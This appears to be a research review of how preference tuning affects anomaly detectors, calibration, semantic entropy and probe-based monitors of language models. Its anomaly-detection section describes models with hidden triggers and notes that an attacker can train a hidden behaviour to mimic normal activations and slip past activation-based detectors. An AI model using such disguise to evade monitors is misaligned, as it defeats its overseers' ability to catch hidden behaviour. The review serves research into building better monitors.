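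### Detecting hidden behaviour, and the cost of an old reference

Anomaly detectors would be most useful for catching behaviour that developers don't know to look for. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when a prompt contained certain names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others.

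*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced such models with two names, Alice and Bob, which a detector could learn to recognise. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each type. They fitted the detectors to easy, correctly answered questions with four of the names, then tested them on hard questions with new names.

The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Averaged over all detectors, the AUC on Llama ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 for arithmetic, but from 0.42 to 0.53 for the other tasks reported. Llama had barely learned the faulty rule on some of those tasks, but the detectors also did badly on tasks where it had learned the rule, such as judging the sentiment of a text.

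The detectors' success depended largely on the squared distance between the average activations for the two types of name, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a normalising flow, a network that maps activations reversibly onto a simple distribution so that it can calculate how likely each activation is. They trained the flow on the base version of Llama and counted unlikely activations as anomalies. Applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models, this method had an average AUC of 0.581. When they recomputed the mean and covariance of the flow's outputs on normal questions, without retraining the flow, the average rose to 0.737. On addition problems, the AUC rose from 0.475 to 0.994.

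The old flow had therefore preserved the useful information, and the failure came from an outdated standard of what was normal. But fine-tuning may not be the only cause. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the group's own account of these experiments, notes that the unusual prompts could also have shifted the activations. EleutherAI found the overall results discouraging and gave this line of work a lower priority.

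An attacker can make detection harder by training a hidden behaviour to produce normal-looking activations, which shrinks the displacement without changing the normal spread. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors based on activations can miss behaviours disguised this way. The paper's method instead estimates how far trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input, and it had an AUC of at least 0.98 on language models with several types of hidden trigger.

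An old reference is sometimes useful because it shows what training has changed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the distance between a model's answers after RLHF and its answers after SFT, and treats large distances as a sign of reward hacking. It measures these distances in a reward model's internal representations, so they don't show whether the tuned model's own activations narrowed. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also uses an earlier reference, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning.

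### A test of preference tuning alone

Researchers could test how preference tuning affects anomaly detectors by using the published Tülu 3 checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. They would fit a detector to the SFT model's activations on normal conversations, then run it on the DPO model twice, once unchanged and once refitted on the same conversations. They should give both models identical text in the same chat template and use separate normal data to set the threshold for each run, for example at 1% false alarms. An additional run with the old detector and threshold would show what happens when a developer updates the model but not the monitor.

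The anomalies should include jailbreaks, deceptive answers and a hidden trigger planted before DPO, as well as harmless oddities such as an unfamiliar language. Researchers should choose the layer without looking at any of these. For each kind of anomaly, they should report the displacement and the normal spread separately, along with the effective rank of the same activations. They would also need a control model given the same amount of further SFT instead of DPO, because any additional training could make the old detector out of date.

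## What happens to calibration and to uncertainty measured by resampling

Preference tuning usually makes a language model overconfident, so that answers it assigns 90% probability are right much less than 90% of the time. This supports the fourth premise's claim about confidence, but not the idea that narrower activations are the cause. Developers can correct much of the overconfidence afterwards. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is a harder problem, because repeated sampling then shows no uncertainty.

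### Calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none, so the ECE is (60/100) × 0.2 = 0.12.

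A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gives every option on a four-option test a probability of 25%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. A model can also have a high ECE and confidence that separates them perfectly. Suppose it is 99% confident in all its right answers and 98% confident in all its wrong ones, and half its answers are wrong. Its ECE is nearly 0.5, but a monitor that flags answers below 98.5% confidence would catch every mistake and flag no right answers, so its AUC is 1.

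Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways:

- from token probabilities, such as the probability of the letter B on a multiple-choice test
- from words, by asking the model how sure it is
- from agreement, by sampling several answers and counting how many match

### The first reports

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labelled the options with letters. Models trained further with RLHF looked miscalibrated, but the same temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration after RLHF widely known.

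The correction divides every token's score by the temperature T before the softmax. With two options, this divides the log-odds by T. At a temperature of 2.5, an option's probability falls from 98.3% to 83%, because its log-odds fall from 4.05 to 1.62. A monitor can apply the correction when it computes confidence, without changing how the model generates text.

The optimum of preference training suggests why a single temperature can work. In the earlier 60–40 example with β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the raters' log-odds by 10, so a temperature of 10 would restore the original split. Real tuning won't multiply all log-odds by the same factor, so a single temperature corrects only part of the error.

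### Newer measurements

The loss of calibration still appears in more recent models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, running each tuned model with and without its chat template. The table shows the ECE of the token probabilities.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
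|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average and the chat template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the training. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points before the template was added. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have given nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%.

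These tuned models had been through several stages of post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning. Slocum and colleagues isolated DPO by applying it to a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through SFT. DPO made calibration on TruthfulQA and MMLU significantly worse. They also trained models with Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy term its own coefficient. With a large enough coefficient, these models were better calibrated than the SFT model they started from and about as accurate as the DPO model. Both methods used the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the overconfidence.

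*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result from training Qwen3 4B on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The SFT model was well calibrated, while DPO and GRPO made calibration worse. The preferred answers were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty answer. Human raters' tastes therefore did not contribute to the worse calibration.

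*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to restore calibration after DPO: fitting a temperature, and further SFT on 3,000 exam questions with their correct answers. The table shows the ECE on new questions from the same exams.

| Model | After DPO | With a fitted temperature | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
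| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The repairs also improved calibration on a science exam that neither repair had used, though adjusting the temperature lowered OLMo 2's expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.133 to 0.116. Further SFT lowered it to 0.023. The models' answers to ordinary chat prompts stayed about as good as before.

The starting values probably overstate the typical calibration problem, because Xiao and colleagues chose poorly calibrated models. They left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests.

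The Tülu result is also evidence against the idea that narrower activations cause poor calibration. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose during DPO in Tülu 3.1, which follows nearly the same recipe as Tülu 3. If Tülu 3 behaved the same way, its token probabilities were badly calibrated even though DPO had spread its activations over more dimensions.

Other remedies use the base model, which is usually still well calibrated. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses it to adjust the tuned model's confidence without changing any weights. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) instead trains the model and the calibration settings together, with one objective to reduce overconfidence and another to preserve accuracy.

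### Why the training objective matters

Correcting a miscalibrated probability lowers a model's pretraining loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, and the remaining 30% to a single alternative. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673.

If training rewards correct answers and one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%, the model earns the most reward by always giving the first. A KL penalty limits this tendency, but the usual penalties are weak. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

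In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its loss. They then assumed that the model learns any such adjustment during pretraining if it is easy to learn. To make such an adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer.

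Experiments testing the theory sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one training chain built on Mistral 7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

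Models can be poorly calibrated even without preference tuning. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Some of the calibration error in a reasoning model may therefore come from the reasoning itself.

SFT has mixed effects. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes of miscalibration. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that SFT on a specific task can make token probabilities better at ranking answers by quality. On a reading-comprehension test, SFT raised the average token probability's score from 0.06 to 0.35, where 0 is no better than chance. On school mathematics, the score stayed close to 0.

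### Entropy neurons

Du and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network by examining entropy neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward block and have large weights but barely change the ranking of tokens. These neurons make the activation longer, so the normalisation step before the output shrinks all the token scores together, much as a higher temperature would.

Du and colleagues tested whether post-training had changed this mechanism by comparing the entropy neurons of base and post-trained models. To identify these neurons, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, then selected the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. The base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

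The comparison covers the neurons' weights but not how strongly they fire. Earlier layers could activate the same neurons less after tuning, which would make the model more confident. Measuring the neurons' activity on the same questions before and after DPO would test this.

### Confidence in words

A temperature correction doesn't stop a model from sounding too sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that chat models used emphatic phrases more than hedged ones even at the highest available temperatures. The training reward may be partly responsible. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training on these scores would discourage hedging, though it would also favour plain answers over emphatic ones.

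Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six models how likely each multiple-choice option was to be correct. The models answered with a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In a third version, the researchers asked whether the option was correct and took the probability of the token "true", a measure called P(True). The table shows the average ECE.

| Measure | Base | Tuned, chat template |
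|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Tuning made all three measures worse, but even the base models were poor at stating their confidence. The high values are partly due to the test, in which three of every four options were wrong. A model that answered "90%" every time would have an ECE of 0.65.

The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own. Moving the same answer from the model's turn to the user's turn lowered confidence by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend this as a training-free remedy. But because most of the options were wrong, lowering confidence in every option would have reduced the ECE, so the change may not help a monitor tell right answers from wrong ones.

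### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. A split of six to four gives −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67, and ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. A monitor treats high values as a warning. The method fails when a model keeps repeating the same mistake.

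In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied how often this could happen on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Liu sampled ten answers per question, mostly from Qwen3 14B, and grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

Liu then compared models at different stages of training on the first 200 questions.

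| Model | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

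Liu concludes from thin evidence that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse. In the Mistral chain, the number of questions with one group rose from three to eight during DPO, but the average number of groups fell by about the same amount in each stage. In the Tülu chain, the average rose again after SFT, and the last stage included RLVR as well as DPO. The largest change was in Qwen3, which has no public SFT checkpoint, so nobody can tell which stage caused it.

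Tülu 3 also shows that different measures of confidence can give different results. Its answers to open questions stayed almost as varied as the base model's, but Xiao and colleagues found its token probabilities badly overconfident on multiple-choice exams.

### How the grouping method changes the result

The share of questions whose answers all fall into one group depends heavily on how Liu grouped the answers. Besides matching letter pairs, Liu tried converting answers into vectors with an embedding model and grouping similar vectors, and grouping two answers only if, according to an entailment model, each implied the other.

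| Method | Questions | Qwen3 14B instruct, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | All 790 | 40% |
| Embeddings | All 790 | 79% |
| Letter pairs | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Entailment | First 200 | 6–9% |

Slightly loosening or tightening the threshold also moved the share of questions with a single answer group, as measured by embeddings, between 60% and 92%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, grouping by letter pairs put all answers in one group on 1.0% of questions, while two different embedding models did so on 78% and 92% of a smaller set. The two embedding models also disagreed about which questions had the least varied answers, with a correlation of 0.03 between their group counts. It seems likely that at least one of them is poor at detecting whether two answers mean the same thing, although Liu treats these results as independent confirmation that answers are uniform.

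Answer length also has a large effect. Most of the tests cut answers off after 40 tokens. At that length, grouping by letter pairs put all ten Qwen3 answers in one group for 32% of 50 questions, compared with only 8% at 200 tokens.

The difference between base and instruct models is too large to dismiss, but it is unclear how much of it is a difference in meaning. The stage comparisons all grouped answers by letter pairs, which can separate two answers that say the same thing in different words. Base models tend to ramble, so some of their extra groups may reflect only wording. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence about meaning because they used a language model to extract and match the answers.

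### What repeated answers hide

When all ten answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. A detector that gives every case the same score has an AUC of 0.5, so Liu's AUC of 0.5 for these questions follows from the definition and isn't an additional finding.

A single group also isn't a fault in itself, since a model that knows the capital of France should answer Paris every time. Agreement is misleading only when the repeated answer is often wrong, and TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

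Token entropy, the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities averaged over an answer, still gave some signal of wrong answers on the questions with one group, with an AUC of 0.603. In the Mistral chain, tuning reduced this uncertainty without removing it. Average token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO.

Token entropy's advantage over resampling was small, however. Across all 790 questions, it had an AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy and 0.588 for a simpler measure of agreement between five samples. Semantic entropy reached only 0.572 even on questions with more than one group, so repeated answers explain only part of its weakness on TruthfulQA. Liu compared the number of groups in base and instruct models but not error detection, so the comparison doesn't show that semantic entropy worked better before tuning.

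Asking the model whether its answer was true was worse than either method. P(True) had an AUC of 0.427, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The model judged 89.7% of its answers to be true, but only 41.9% were right.

Token entropy did better on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with an AUC of up to 0.724. Answering only the lowest-entropy half of the problems raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Even there, answer length predicted errors better, with an AUC of 0.849, because wrong solutions tended to be longer.

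### Whether activations keep the uncertainty

A model's activations could show that an answer is unreliable even if the model gives that answer in every sample. A probe can read the activations before the first token of the answer, so it doesn't depend on differences between samples.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a question would produce high or low semantic entropy. The probes worked across several models and datasets, even when they used only the last token of the question. A monitor using them would not need to sample multiple answers. But the probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, so they also treat a repeated mistake as certain. Probes trained on whether answers were right avoid this problem, and they did better on questions similar to their training data.

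Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The ability partly carried over from trivia to mathematics and code, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on the new tasks. A developer would therefore need labelled examples from each kind of task.

The evidence from tuned models is encouraging but indirect. Du and colleagues found that truthfulness probes stayed accurate after tuning, but tested them on short statements supplied by the researchers, not on the model's own answers. Liu cites two recent detectors that use internal activations, HALT and HalluShift, with AUCs of 0.877 and 0.899. HalluShift's figure comes from TruthfulQA, where token entropy had an AUC of 0.599, but Liu took both detectors' figures from other papers and didn't run the detectors on the same answers. In *Detection Without Correction*,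 probes had no such advantage over output confidence in the larger models.

None of these experiments tested a probe specifically on questions where a tuned model repeats one answer. Researchers could train a correctness probe on some of those questions and compare it with token entropy on the rest. If the probe did better, the activations would contain uncertainty that the output probabilities had lost.

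### What a monitor can use

A monitor that reads only text can estimate how often a model is right, but it can't always identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, never changes its answer to any of them, and is right on 80. A developer with labelled examples can set the monitor's confidence for such cases to 80%, which makes it perfectly calibrated, but the monitor still can't identify the 20 wrong answers.

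Rewording the question may help reveal a model's uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and found that the chat model's answers depended more on how a question was phrased. Ten samples of one wording can therefore miss disagreement that would appear across ten paraphrases. Verbalized sampling might also bring out alternative answers, but its gains so far are mostly in creative writing, where variety doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty.

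A monitor with access to token probabilities can rank answers that look identical. On Liu's questions with one group, token entropy would score a random wrong answer above a random right one about 60% of the time, without extra sampling. A developer can also recalibrate these scores, as Liu did by fitting a logistic curve, which lowered the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021. This improves calibration but doesn't help the monitor catch more mistakes, because the curve leaves the ranking unchanged.

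A developer with access to activations can also train a probe to distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The probe needs labelled data and may need retraining after each round of tuning, but it's the only one of these options that could find a mistake when the output probabilities show no uncertainty.
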